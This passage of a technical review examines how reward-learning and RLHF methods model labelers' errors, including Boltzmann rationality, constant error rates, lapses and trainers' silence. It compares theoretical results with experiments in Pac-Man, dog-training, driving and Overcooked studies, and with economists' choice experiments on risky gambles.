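When only one action is optimal, a C above one half always meets the second condition. To meet the first, the person must also make every possible mistake at least occasionally. People who choose evenly among the optimal actions and evenly among the wrong ones meet both conditions whenever C is below 1 and exceeds the share of actions that are optimal. The last row fails the second condition only because the learner overlooks one of two equally good actions, and it would still act optimally in that state. A person with a C of 1 never makes mistakes and so fails the first condition, but Skalse and Abate expect most reasonable algorithms to handle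 actions that never occur.

The theorem covers people who choose actions themselves, but it does not directly cover right/wrong labels. The Boltzmann model applies to such labels only through one of the comparisons described earlier.

A stricter test requires the inferred rewards to rank all policies correctly, including flawed ones. Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann learner passes only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, though the person's β can differ from the one assumed. The learner therefore fails with the fixed-rate chooser. If this person takes each wrong action equally often, the learner concludes that moving left is as bad as stepping into the ghost. It will then prefer a policy that goes right 99% of the time and dies 1% of the time to one that alternates between right and left, although the second earns about 9 points more on average.

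A learner that assumes perfect optimality tolerates no error in its model of the person. If the person ever goes left by mistake, the learner infers that left is as good as right. If two moves are equally good and the person takes only one, it infers that the other is worse.

These results describe what a learner would infer from unlimited data. Suppose that in some state, a person takes the only optimal action 26% of the time and each of three wrong ones 24.7% of the time. This person meets both conditions, but a learner would need to see about 7,700 of their choices in that state to rank the optimal action above a given wrong one with 95% reliability.

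The learner must also know how actions lead to new states and the *discount factor*, the number below 1 by which a person multiplies rewards that arrive one step later. If it gets either wrong, the guarantee generally fails, even if the person is otherwise Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate expect small errors of this kind to have small effects, but their framework classifies reward functions only as equivalent or not, so it cannot measure the size of an effect. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) instead uses a distance between reward functions. By that measure, the Boltzmann model is robust to behaviour that would be Boltzmann-rational for a reward function close to the true one.

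Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also measure how errors in the human model affect the inferred rewards. They first prove that, for any set of observed actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles, a person could behave almost exactly as the learner assumes yet have true rewards very far from the ones it infers. They construct this person by changing the probabilities only at the exact actions in the data.

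Real people are unlikely to have biases tailored to a dataset. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly curved, single-peaked function of the reward parameters. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

(2/c) × average divergence between the assumed and true behaviour

where c measures the curvature, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A better model of the person therefore gives a tighter guarantee.

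The guarantee can still be too weak to use. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence between assumed and actual behaviour in terms of the assumed and true discount factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 (assumed) and 0.9 (true), the bound is 720, which allows the two behaviours to be almost completely different.

Their simulations were more encouraging. In small grid worlds and a moon-landing game, the reward error rose steadily with the divergence, without sudden jumps. They also trained a program to imitate ten people playing the landing game, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. The learner's estimate of the reward improved as its assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this imitation. That supports the theory, although sudden jumps are also unlikely when two behaviours are blended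 gradually.

### Why behaviour alone cannot identify the bias

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a labeler's biases and values cannot be learned together from the same data without further assumptions. Learning both would help, since the assumed model matters so much. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are.

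The same behaviour therefore fits all of the following people:

- someone who wants nothing and acts out of habit
- someone who wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly
- someone who wants the opposite, and fails perfectly

Preferring simple explanations does not exclude such descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and show that these three are among the simplest available. A realistic account of a person's biases needs much more detail. It would have to include, for example, that people who have just thought of the last digits of their social security number let those digits affect what they will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the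 program's length, so simplicity can't even determine whether a person wants something or its opposite.

The claim that realistic accounts are more complex is a conjecture supported by examples, and the results about simplicity depend on choosing a reasonable programming language. The first theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture or the choice of language. It generalises the ambiguities between C and 1 − C and between positive and negative β, which also can't be resolved by collecting more labels.

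Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people want or how they err that do not come from observing them. The methods in earlier sections all make such assumptions. Examples are the assumption that C is above one half, TriTrust's reliance on the majority, and Skalse and Abate's second condition, that people most often do what is best for them. Golden questions use outside knowledge of the right answers, but applying the result to other questions assumes that the labeler errs in the same way on those.

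### A short-sighted person

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how well a learner infers a person's reward function with and without information about the person's bias. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and Boltzmann noise. Each simulated person acted in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, and the learner used Bayes' rule to infer which one the person had.

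When the learner knew the person's bias exactly, seven of the eight kinds of bias could, at their most informative strength, lead to better inferences than perfectly rational behaviour would. Many other strengths led to worse inferences. The learner did far worse when it assumed Boltzmann noise with a β of 10 but the person had some other bias. The harm was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality under the correct model, and could leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the person's behaviour.

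Their example of a short-sighted person shows how both results come about. An icy grid has a hole, a large reward far away and a small one nearby. A far-sighted person detours around the hole to the large reward whether the small one is worth 0 or 1, so the behaviour doesn't reveal the small reward's value. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes to the small reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so a learner that already knows the person's horizon can infer that value.

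In a simplified version of the example, the learner doesn't know the value of either reward. Each can be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all 25 combinations are equally likely. The near reward is actually worth 1 and the far one 4, but the person can't see that far and goes to the near one. The table shows the probability each learner gives to the true combination after seeing the person's choice. The Boltzmann learners treat the trip as a choice between the two rewards.

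| What the learner assumes | Probability of the true combination |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ignores the trip) | 0.04 |
| The person sees only the near reward | 0.05 |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.5 | 0.015 |
| Boltzmann, β = 10 | 0.000000000000007 |

The learner with the correct model correctly infers only that the near reward is not worthless. The Boltzmann learners infer that the near reward is probably the larger one. At a β of 10 they are nearly certain, because they assume a careful person who could see both rewards would almost never choose the smaller. The trip misleads a Boltzmann learner at any positive β, but less so when β is low.

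Chan and colleagues found a similar benefit from known short-sightedness in a driving simulation, where a driver with one of four possible rewards had to merge between two other cars. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, and the learner gave the true reward a probability of about 0.25, the same as guessing. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who strongly valued speed drove off the road to overtake, and the probability rose to about 0.50.

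The learner usually did better when it assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than when it assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness was better than ignoring short-sightedness. These findings are compatible with Hong and colleagues' more optimistic ones, because Hong and colleagues' bound allows a large error when the person behaves very differently from the model, as a strongly short-sighted person does from a Boltzmann-rational one.

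### Fitting β to biased feedback

Chan and colleagues kept β at 10, so part of the damage may have come from assuming the person was careful. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether a fitted β would be enough. Their simulated people moved around a 10 × 10 grid of coloured tiles, with a different reward for each colour. They gave feedback by demonstrating a route, comparing two routes, or stopping a robot partway along one.

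Ghosal and colleagues compared three learners. The default learner assumed a β of 1. The fitted learner first estimated β from feedback requested five times on each of four known reward functions. The third learner, the oracle, was given the exact bias in the tests with biased people. The researchers scored each learner by its regret, which is 0 if the learner does as well as it would with the true rewards and 1 if it does no better than acting at random.

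When people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted learner did about as well as one that knew the true β, and much better than the default when people were very noisy. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Under the true rewards, the probability of choosing an option is at most exp(−β × loss), where the loss is how much worse that option is than the best one. For a loss of 3, this is 0.22 at a β of 0.5 and about 10⁻¹³ at a β of 10, so a learner that assumes a high β will nearly rule out the true rewards after one such mistake.

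Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a low β is safe when the person chooses perfectly, because the true rewards then fit the data best at any β. Their proof omits the softmax denominator. If someone picks A over B and the true reward gap is 1, a gap of 2 makes that choice more probable than the true gap does at any finite β above zero, so the true rewards don't fit best. The case for erring toward a low β therefore depends on the simulations and the danger of overconfidence.

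This advice is the reverse of Griffith and colleagues' recommendation to overestimate C, but the two settings differ. An Advise agent also learns from rewards, which can eventually correct its mistakes, and it tended to give its own experience too much weight. Ghosal and colleagues' learner had only five pieces of feedback and no other information.

They then gave the simulated people biases in how they planned their demonstrations:

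- Short-sighted people gave too little weight to later rewards.
- People with an extremal bias cared mainly about the most intense moment of a route.
- Optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and pessimists underestimated it.

Fitting β lowered the regret for the first two biases but not for optimism or pessimism, and the oracle often did much better still. When people were both short-sighted and subject to the extremal bias, the regret was 0.37 for the default, 0.11 for the fitted learner and 0.05 for the oracle. The last two are too close to distinguish, given their standard errors of 0.08 and 0.10. Fitting β also helped with short-sighted comparisons but made little difference when people stopped the robot.

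Fitting a Boltzmann model can fail in two ways. With extreme optimism or pessimism, no combination of reward function and β reproduces the person's behaviour well. The best β also differs between reward functions, so a value estimated during calibration may be wrong for the real task. With extreme short-sightedness, the model fits the behaviour closely, but does so about equally well with every candidate reward function, so the learner can't identify the true one.

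Ghosal and colleagues ran a small user study in which seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by giving the controls slippery dynamics. For each reward function, they estimated a person's β from that person's feedback on the other four. The fitted β worked better than the default for demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because the fitted β can show that a person demonstrates badly, and the learner can then request comparisons instead.

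The study shows that using a separate β for each person and type of feedback can be better than using a standard value. It had seven participants, and its task was designed to make the two types of feedback differ, so it can't show how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

### A different β for each response

All of these learners used one β for many answers. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every answer its own. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a labeler's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. The β for that comparison is

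β = σ(k × (θ − D))

where θ is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. In their main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5. Answers that look biased have almost no influence on the reward model.

The data came from questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. One question describes a politically active woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. The labels were simulated, with the biased answer winning three times as many comparisons as the correct one.

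The dataset had about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases, and Horter and colleagues held out 2,900 cases for testing. The trained model answered 67.6% of these correctly, compared with 42.4% for the original model without this training. Models trained with the same β for every label, or with random β values, answered about 1.7% correctly.

A constant β was bound to fail. If the biased answer wins three times out of four, the fitted βg is ln 3 in its favour, where g is the gap between the two answers, and changing β only rescales g. With a separate β for each label, the correct answer comes out ahead if the β of its one label is more than three times the β of each of the three biased labels. With a β of 0.95 for the correct label and 0.05 for each biased one, the fitted gap is about 2.6 in favour of the correct answer.

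Since β never falls below zero, the method can discard a biased label but can't reverse it. It therefore needs some labelers to answer correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.7% with equal numbers of biased and correct labels, and fell to 53.5% with five biased labels for each correct one.

It also matters that the judge assesses the chosen answer rather than just the question. In a smaller experiment with 205 questions, 21 of them used for testing, a version that lowered β for every answer to a question likely to cause bias got 9.4% right, about the same as a constant β. The version that judged the chosen answer got 54.6%. People who avoid a common trap provide the most useful labels, and the first version discounts those labels along with the mistakes.

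The judge supplies the outside knowledge that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. Horter and colleagues also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the biases on which the judge was usually wrong, and reversed its scores for those biases, much as a C below one half reverses the labels of an unreliable person. The results closely followed the judge's ability. Compared with a constant β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which it was close to guessing. If a judge shares a labeler's bias, it will give the biased answers a high β, and the reward model will learn them as if they were careful judgements.

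## Experiments with people who train or work with agents

Simulated labelers make only the errors their designers give them. Real people may disagree about what counts as a right move, and they often don't answer.

### One way to win, or several

Cederborg and colleagues tested whether people's labels would help a Pac-Man agent as much as a simulated teacher's. All 26 volunteers judged the same recorded moves on two boards, so differences in the results couldn't come from some volunteers having watched better games. Each volunteer's labels then guided agents as they learned over 1,000 games, and the score was the average number of points per game. Every agent eventually learned to play optimally, so a higher score mostly reflects faster learning.

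The simulated teacher, or oracle, used a policy that always won. It approved of moves the policy would have made, disapproved of others, and gave no feedback on moves that had never come up during the policy's training. Cederborg and colleagues expected people to do worse than the oracle, but people did better.

| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
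| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, with no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

On Board 2, people improved on the oracle by as much as the oracle improved on having no teacher. On Board 3, their lead over the oracle was more than twice as large. The published margins of error for people are 1 and 4 points, but they were calculated as if 30 learning runs from the same volunteer were independent. Even if all the variation came from differences between volunteers, the margins would be about 6 and 22 points, and people would still be ahead of the oracle.

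Cederborg and colleagues found that the oracle had labelled some moves "wrong" that also led to a win, because its own policy would have moved differently. The agent estimated each action's probability of being optimal separately and assumed a consistency rate (C) of 0.7. One "wrong" label lowered a good move's probability to 0.3, while an unlabelled step into the ghost stayed at the initial 0.5. The oracle was reliable when only one move would escape the ghost. People could approve of several good strategies, but the formula in Advise assumes that only one action is optimal.

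This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it with an oracle that approved of every winning move. The comparison also can't show how accurate people are. The oracle made no random mistakes but was always wrong about some good moves, so a person could make quite a few random mistakes and still be the better teacher.

Cederborg and colleagues conclude that the algorithm's assumptions about people are reasonable, which is too strong for the assumption of a fixed C. They chose 0.7 without measuring it, used it for every volunteer and tried no other noise model. Labels from people who erred mainly on close calls, rather than at a fixed rate, would probably have helped the agent too. They also concede, in a footnote about repeated mistakes, that labels on the same move may not be independent.

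The recordings would have allowed a better test of whether C was constant. 26 people judged the same moves, and a computer can calculate the value of every move in such a small game, so their accuracy on near-ties could have been compared with their accuracy on obvious blunders.

### What people mean by silence

The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time. Griffith and colleagues' formulas ignore silence, but a person might stay silent because a move was fine, because it was bad, or because they couldn't decide.

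After the first round, Cederborg and colleagues gave the volunteers new instructions. They told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and asked them to press "b" whenever it could have done better and "c" only when they were sure it had taken the best action. They told the other half that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better, and asked them to press "c" for reasonably good moves and "b" only for serious mistakes. Both groups then judged mirror images of the earlier recordings, so that they would see the same moves without recognising them.

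The first instruction lowered the scores by 15 and 42 points, while the second made little difference. Tiredness can't easily explain the drop, since both groups were equally far into the session. A more likely reason is that the first instruction also changed the standard for a label. Someone who presses "b" whenever a better move existed will criticise harmless detours, much as the oracle did, and this group's scores nearly matched the oracle's. A labeler's C therefore depends on what the designer asks them to call "right".

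Cederborg and colleagues also took the labels from the first round and assigned a label to each silence. The agent learned faster when they counted silence as approval, even with volunteers who had been told that silence meant the move could have been better.

That doesn't prove that people stay silent when they approve. The recorded moves were better than random ones, so labelling them all "good" also worked better than labelling them all "bad". Suppose 80% of the recorded moves were good, and people were twice as likely to stay silent after a bad move as after a good one. Silence would then lower the chance that a move was good from 80% to 67% (odds of 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1), which is still above the 50% the formula gives an unlabelled move. Counting silence as approval would help by correcting a prior that was too low.

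### A constant error rate with habits of silence

Some learning methods turn positive and negative labels into rewards of +1 and −1, and treat silence as a reward of 0. In *Learning Something from Nothing*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out that it is unclear what an agent should do with a 0. It could keep the same action, because 0 is better than −1, or try another that might get +1.

Their alternative keeps a constant error rate and adds two probabilities that describe how often each trainer stays silent. The trainer first judges whether the action was correct, and errs with probability ε (1 − C in the earlier notation). If the trainer thinks the action was correct, they stay silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise reward it. If they think it was incorrect, they stay silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punish it.

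| Response | Probability if the action is correct | Probability if the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

A reward has the same weight as in Advise, because (1 − μ₊) cancels when we divide the probability of a reward after a correct action by its probability after a wrong one, leaving (1 − ε)/ε. Silence is uninformative if μ₊ and μ₋ are equal. But suppose ε is 0.05 and the trainer rewards nearly every action they like but rarely punishes, so that μ₊ is 0.1 and μ₋ is 0.9. The probability of silence is then 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after a wrong one. Silence is therefore about 6 times as likely after a wrong action as after a correct one, while an explicit punishment is 19 times as likely.

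Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built two algorithms on this model. The first, SABL, needs to know the trainer's habits in advance. The second, I-SABL, infers them. Once explicit labels have made the right action in some situations fairly clear, the algorithm can see whether the trainer tends to be silent after right actions or wrong ones. It then uses that habit to interpret silence elsewhere, and repeats both steps until its answers stop changing. In each situation it picks the action with the highest value of

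w × d + s × n

where d and w are the net label count and the weight of one label, as in Advise, n is the number of silences after that action, and s is the weight of one silence, averaged over the habits that fit the record. In the example above, with known habits, s is ln(0.14/0.86), or −1.8. If s is 0, the ranking is the same as in Advise. Like Griffith and colleagues' main formula, the model assumes one correct action per situation.

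People tested the algorithms by training a cartoon dog to chase rats away from a field. A rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog had to run towards the correct side. In the first study, 71 of 126 users trained at least one dog to the end. The version of SABL that ignores silence learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that treat labels as numerical rewards. In the second study, which had 43 users, I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the same version of SABL.

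The noise model can't entirely explain the first result. SABL counts only the last label a trainer gives for an action, so the trainer can correct a mistake immediately. The other two methods add up all the labels. The second comparison is cleaner because both algorithms treat explicit labels the same way. I-SABL had no clear advantage early in training, which makes sense if it first needs labels to work out the trainer's habits.

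Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, also counted how often trainers used each strategy. They called a trainer "balanced" if the trainer gave explicit labels more than half the time after both right and wrong actions, and "reward-focused" if the trainer did so only after right ones. The study's second group of trainers came from the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk.

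| Strategy | Volunteers, many with dog-training experience | Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 93 sessions (41%) | 446 sessions (86%) |
| Reward-focused | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Mostly silent | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Replacing the dog with a robot, a snake or an arrow made no significant difference. In the first volunteer study, trainers kept to one strategy throughout about 85% of sessions. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, and one trainer said they began punishing mistakes once the dog had learned what to do. The model doesn't account for the fact that a silence early in such a session means something different from one near the end.

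An algorithm that misinterprets a trainer's silence can do worse than one that ignores it. With simulated reward-focused trainers in a 15 × 15 grid, I-SABL identified the intended behaviour after about 69 steps, almost as quickly as SABL did when given the trainer's habits. SABL took 153 steps when it assumed a balanced trainer. When it assumed a punishment-focused trainer, it failed in most runs because it treated each silence after a wrong action as approval.

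### How often people slip on an easy task

Loftin and colleagues estimated the error rate, which Cederborg and colleagues did not. The rate averaged 8.5% among the volunteers (C = 0.915) and 3.4% in the first Mechanical Turk study (C = 0.966). At these values of C, a label should get about three or four times the weight it gets at a C of 0.7.

The rat task has no near-ties. One direction is right, the other three are equally useless, and anyone paying attention can see which is right, so a pure Boltzmann labeler with a reasonable β would almost never be wrong. Some trainers said they had hit the wrong button or pressed it too late, which are errors unrelated to value. If all the errors were such lapses, the lapse rate λ would be 17% for the volunteers and 7% for the Mechanical Turk workers. Christiano and colleagues assumed a rate of 10%, which lies between the two.

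These results support including a constant source of error, but they can't show that the total error rate is constant, because the gap in value between options is always the same size in this task. The same people might have erred much more often if two directions had been almost equally good. Task difficulty matters, since the seven people in Ghosal and colleagues' user study answered their comparisons almost perfectly.

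Loftin and colleagues could base their estimates only on explicit labels, because nobody can tell whether a silent trainer has misjudged an action. For a reward-focused trainer, the share of explicit labels that are wrong depends on how well the agent is doing. If the dog in the earlier example is right a quarter of the time, a trainer with an ε of 0.05 gets 11% of the explicit labels wrong, because most of the trainer's correct judgements are silent disapproval. If the dog is right 90% of the time, only 1% are wrong. For a balanced trainer with the same ε, the share stays at 5%. Some of the difference between the volunteers and the Mechanical Turk workers may therefore come from their habits of silence rather than from how careful they were.

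### Which quantity people compare

The Boltzmann model also needs the right measure of value. Suppose the last pellet is several squares to Pac-Man's right, and a labeler compares two clips, one of a step right and one of a step left. Pac-Man loses 1 point in each clip, so a model based on the rewards within each clip predicts even odds. But the step left leaves Pac-Man two steps further from the pellet than the step right does. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable behaviour, is therefore 2 points higher for the step left, and a model based on it predicts that the labeler will prefer the step right 73% of the time at a β of 0.5. A learner that used the wrong measure would treat a clear preference as noise.

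*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tested which measure people follow. Participants learned to drive a delivery van around a 10 × 10 grid. They gained 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each ordinary step. The instructions translated the points into dollars. After driving the van themselves, participants judged pairs of three-step clips. They could prefer either clip, call them the same or say that they couldn't tell. The analysis used 1,812 answers from 50 people and excluded "can't tell" answers.

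The table gives each model's loss on answers that weren't used to fit it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to people's answers. The last column converts the loss back into a typical probability.

| What the softmax compares | Loss | Typical probability of people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (even odds) | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Summed reward | 0.620 | 0.54 |
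| Regret | 0.573 | 0.56 |
| The three parts of regret, weighted separately | 0.548 | 0.58 |

Regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did, although neither predicted them very well. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because each answer of "the same" has a loss of at least 0.693 under any of these models.

The last model shows how people's preferences differed from regret, which weights a clip's starting state, rewards and final state equally. People gave the rewards and the final state roughly equal weight but gave the starting state only about half as much. They seem to have adjusted too little when a van started in a bad position.

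Using the wrong measure can also mislead a learner. With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, a model based on regret led to near-optimal driving more often than one based on summed reward. With 180 or more, both always did. But the researchers had collected some of these answers specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without them, that model led to driving worse than random moves.

Because the true values were known, this study comes closer than the others to testing the two noise models. People's preferences shifted as the regret gap grew. But the likelihood comparison covered only softmax models, with and without random answers, and had no model with a fixed consistency rate. Leaving aside answers of "the same", a fixed-rate model would reach a loss of 0.573 if people chose the clip with less regret 74% of the time. The loss alone therefore doesn't show that errors depended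 on the size of the gap.

The researchers also added a fitted lapse rate to each model, but this changed none of the losses to three decimal places. This appears to be evidence against a constant source of error.

However, they had already removed many of the people most likely to lapse. Of 143 participants, they excluded 58 who did poorly on a quiz about the task. They also excluded 35 of the remaining 85 (41%) who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. Some of the 35 may have misunderstood the task, but occasional slips alone could have led to this many exclusions. If everyone saw ten pairs of this kind and had a 5% chance of slipping on each, about 40% would slip at least once. Excluding these people removes the errors on wide gaps that distinguish a lapse rate from a pure Boltzmann model, so the test is weak evidence of how often ordinary labelers lapse.

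### Habits in a cooking game

People who work alongside an agent reveal their errors through their actions. In the video game Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and have to cook and deliver soup. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) used recordings of people playing together to test how well different models predict a player's next action. The reward was known, so the models didn't have to infer what the players wanted.

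The Boltzmann model predicted no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. Laidlaw and Dragan attribute this to its assumption that each error is independent of the last. So if a person takes a longer route to work four days in a row, the model still predicts the shorter one on the fifth day.

Their alternative applies the softmax to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

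Each person now keeps one policy, and their actions are evidence of which one. Suppose every Pac-Man player has a habit of going either left or right in some state and follows it 95% of the time. If 27% of players have the left habit, the probability that a new player goes left is 29%. After this player goes left once, the probability that they do so again is 84%. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model, the probability of going left would stay the same however often they had done so.

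In Overcooked, the policy model predicted people's actions nearly as well as a network trained to imitate recordings of other players. It had seen no human play beforehand and learned each player's habits during a game of about three minutes. It also predicted people better when Laidlaw and Dragan tuned it for consistent players than for more random ones. This supports Cederborg and colleagues' suspicion that mistakes repeat, at least when people choose their own actions.

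The Boltzmann model's failure is weaker evidence against the model because Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 for both models instead of fitting it to people. Ten was the lowest value at which the simulated players still scored reasonably well. A fitted β could have predicted the data used to fit it at least as well as random guessing, since a β of 0 is random guessing. The comparison between the two models is still informative because both used the same β.

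Players stood still most of the time. A model that started from random policies, with no information about the reward, appeared to predict people almost as well as the best models, largely because it soon learned to predict that they would do nothing. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded the times when players stood still, the Boltzmann model did better, but still worse than the policy model and the imitation network.

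Laidlaw and Dragan also argue that if the Boltzmann model can't explain people's behaviour when the reward is known, it can't be used to infer the correct reward from behaviour. This is too strong as a general claim, because Skalse and Abate proved that a Boltzmann learner can still find the right policies if people take the optimal actions most often and every other action occasionally. The Overcooked players may not meet that condition. Unless standing still was usually optimal, a Boltzmann learner would infer from their behaviour that they wanted to stand still.

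## Choice experiments in economics: constant or value-dependent error

Most studies of people who train agents adopted one noise model and never tried the other. Economists have compared the two directly since the 1990s, because they needed a noise model to test theories of how people choose between gambles. Such a theory predicts which gamble a person prefers, but people don't always give the same answer. *Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox, 2008) lists experiments in which people often switched when asked the same question again minutes later, although nothing relevant had changed. Economists therefore combine each theory with a noise model. According to *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk* (Wilcox, 2008), the noise model may matter far more than the theory for predicting choices.

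### Three explanations for a changed answer

Suppose someone chooses £30 for certain over an 80% chance of £40, then chooses the gamble a few minutes later. David Harless and Colin Camerer (1994) would attribute the switch to constant error, meaning that people choose the option they don't prefer with the same probability on every question. This is the fixed-consistency model applied to gambles. Economists call a lapse a "tremble", which is equivalent to constant error when there are only two options.

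John Hey and Chris Orme (1994) assumed instead that people misjudge the difference in value between the gambles by a random amount. Economists call this white noise, or the Fechner model after the psychologist Gustav Fechner. It is Thurstone's model if the misjudgements follow a normal distribution, and the Boltzmann model if they follow a logistic distribution.

The third explanation, random preferences, is that the person's taste for risk varies. Wilcox, in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, describes an urn of slightly different preferences, from which the person draws one for each question. The person then answers without error, taking the £30 after drawing a cautious preference and the gamble after drawing a bolder one.

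The three explanations' predictions differ most when one gamble is better in every respect. An 80% chance of £40 *dominates* a 75% chance of £40, because the prize is the same and the odds are better. Under constant error, people choose the worse gamble as often as they err on any other question. Under random preferences, they never choose it, since every preference they might draw favours better odds of the same prize. The white-noise prediction is odd for someone who values gambles at their average payout. The gap is £2 both here and between the 80% chance of £40 and the certain £30, so a Boltzmann chooser with a β of 0.5 per pound would get both questions wrong 27% of the time, even though the one with the dominated gamble takes no thought.

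### Counting wrong predictions

In *Which Error Story is Best?*, Carbone and Hey (1999) compared constant error with white noise on the answers Hey and Orme had collected. Eighty people had answered the same 100 questions twice, several days apart, each time choosing between two gambles or saying they were indifferent. In each session, they played out one of their choices for real money. Carbone and Hey fitted nine theories of preference to each person, once with each kind of error. In the simplest theory, people maximise their average payout, while in others they can distort probabilities or anticipate regret.

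Fitting a theory with constant error comes down to counting its mistakes. Suppose that a theory, with its parameters set in a certain way, predicts k of a person's N answers wrongly. The likelihood of the answers is C^(N − k) × (1 − C)^k, which is highest when C = (N − k)/N. Substituting that value gives a log-likelihood of

(N − k) × ln((N − k)/N) + k × ln(k/N)

As long as k is less than half of N, this rises as k falls. With 100 answers, it is −50.0 for 20 wrong predictions and −32.5 for 10. The best parameters are therefore the ones that give the fewest wrong predictions, regardless of which predictions are wrong.

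Under white noise, the size of a miss matters. In the Boltzmann version, a wrong prediction lowers the log-likelihood by 0.8 if βg is 0.2 and by 5.0 if βg is 5, so one large miss counts as much as about six small ones.

A constant error model uses only the direction of a preference, so it can leave two theories indistinguishable. Zilker (2022), in *Choice Rules Can Affect the Informativeness of Model Comparisons*, gives the example of a 20% chance of $4 against a 25% chance of $3. Expected utility theory, which weights outcomes by their true probabilities, favours the $4 gamble by 0.02 units of value at standard settings. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities, favours it by 0.12. With a constant error rate of 10%, both theories predict that people choose the $4 gamble 90% of the time, so no number of answers to this question could separate them. With a softmax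 and a β of 5, expected utility theory predicts 52% and cumulative prospect theory predicts 65%. This difference helps distinguish the theories only if people's errors do depend on value.

For each person, Carbone and Hey ranked the 18 combinations of theory and error model by log-likelihood, with a penalty for each fitted parameter. The table adds up the results across the nine theories. Position 1 is the best and 18 the worst.

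| | First occasion | Second occasion | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose best combination had constant error | 60 | 56 | 49 |
| People whose best combination had white noise | 20 | 24 | 31 |
| Average position with constant error | 9.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Average position with white noise | 9.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 |

Carbone and Hey conclude that constant error generally fits better when combined with a suitable theory. It ranked first most of the time, and about half of those first places came with a single theory, in which people distort probabilities. But its average rank was no better than white noise's, and its lead in first places was smaller with 200 answers per person than with 100.

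Carbone and Hey's treatment of indifference also seems to have favoured constant error. If a theory predicted that someone would prefer the left gamble, "right" and "indifferent" both counted as mistakes, and the constant-error model didn't have to give them separate probabilities. The white-noise model had to give a probability to each of the three answers. If a theory gets 85 of 100 answers right, and the other 15 are 10 opposite choices and 5 reports of indifference, the constant-error log-likelihood is −42.3. With separate probabilities for the two kinds of mistake, it would be −51.8, a large difference in a ranking where an extra parameter lowers a model's score by 1 point. The treatment makes no difference for people who never reported indifference. Constant error also had a disadvantage, because the search method they used to minimise wrong predictions could miss the best parameters.

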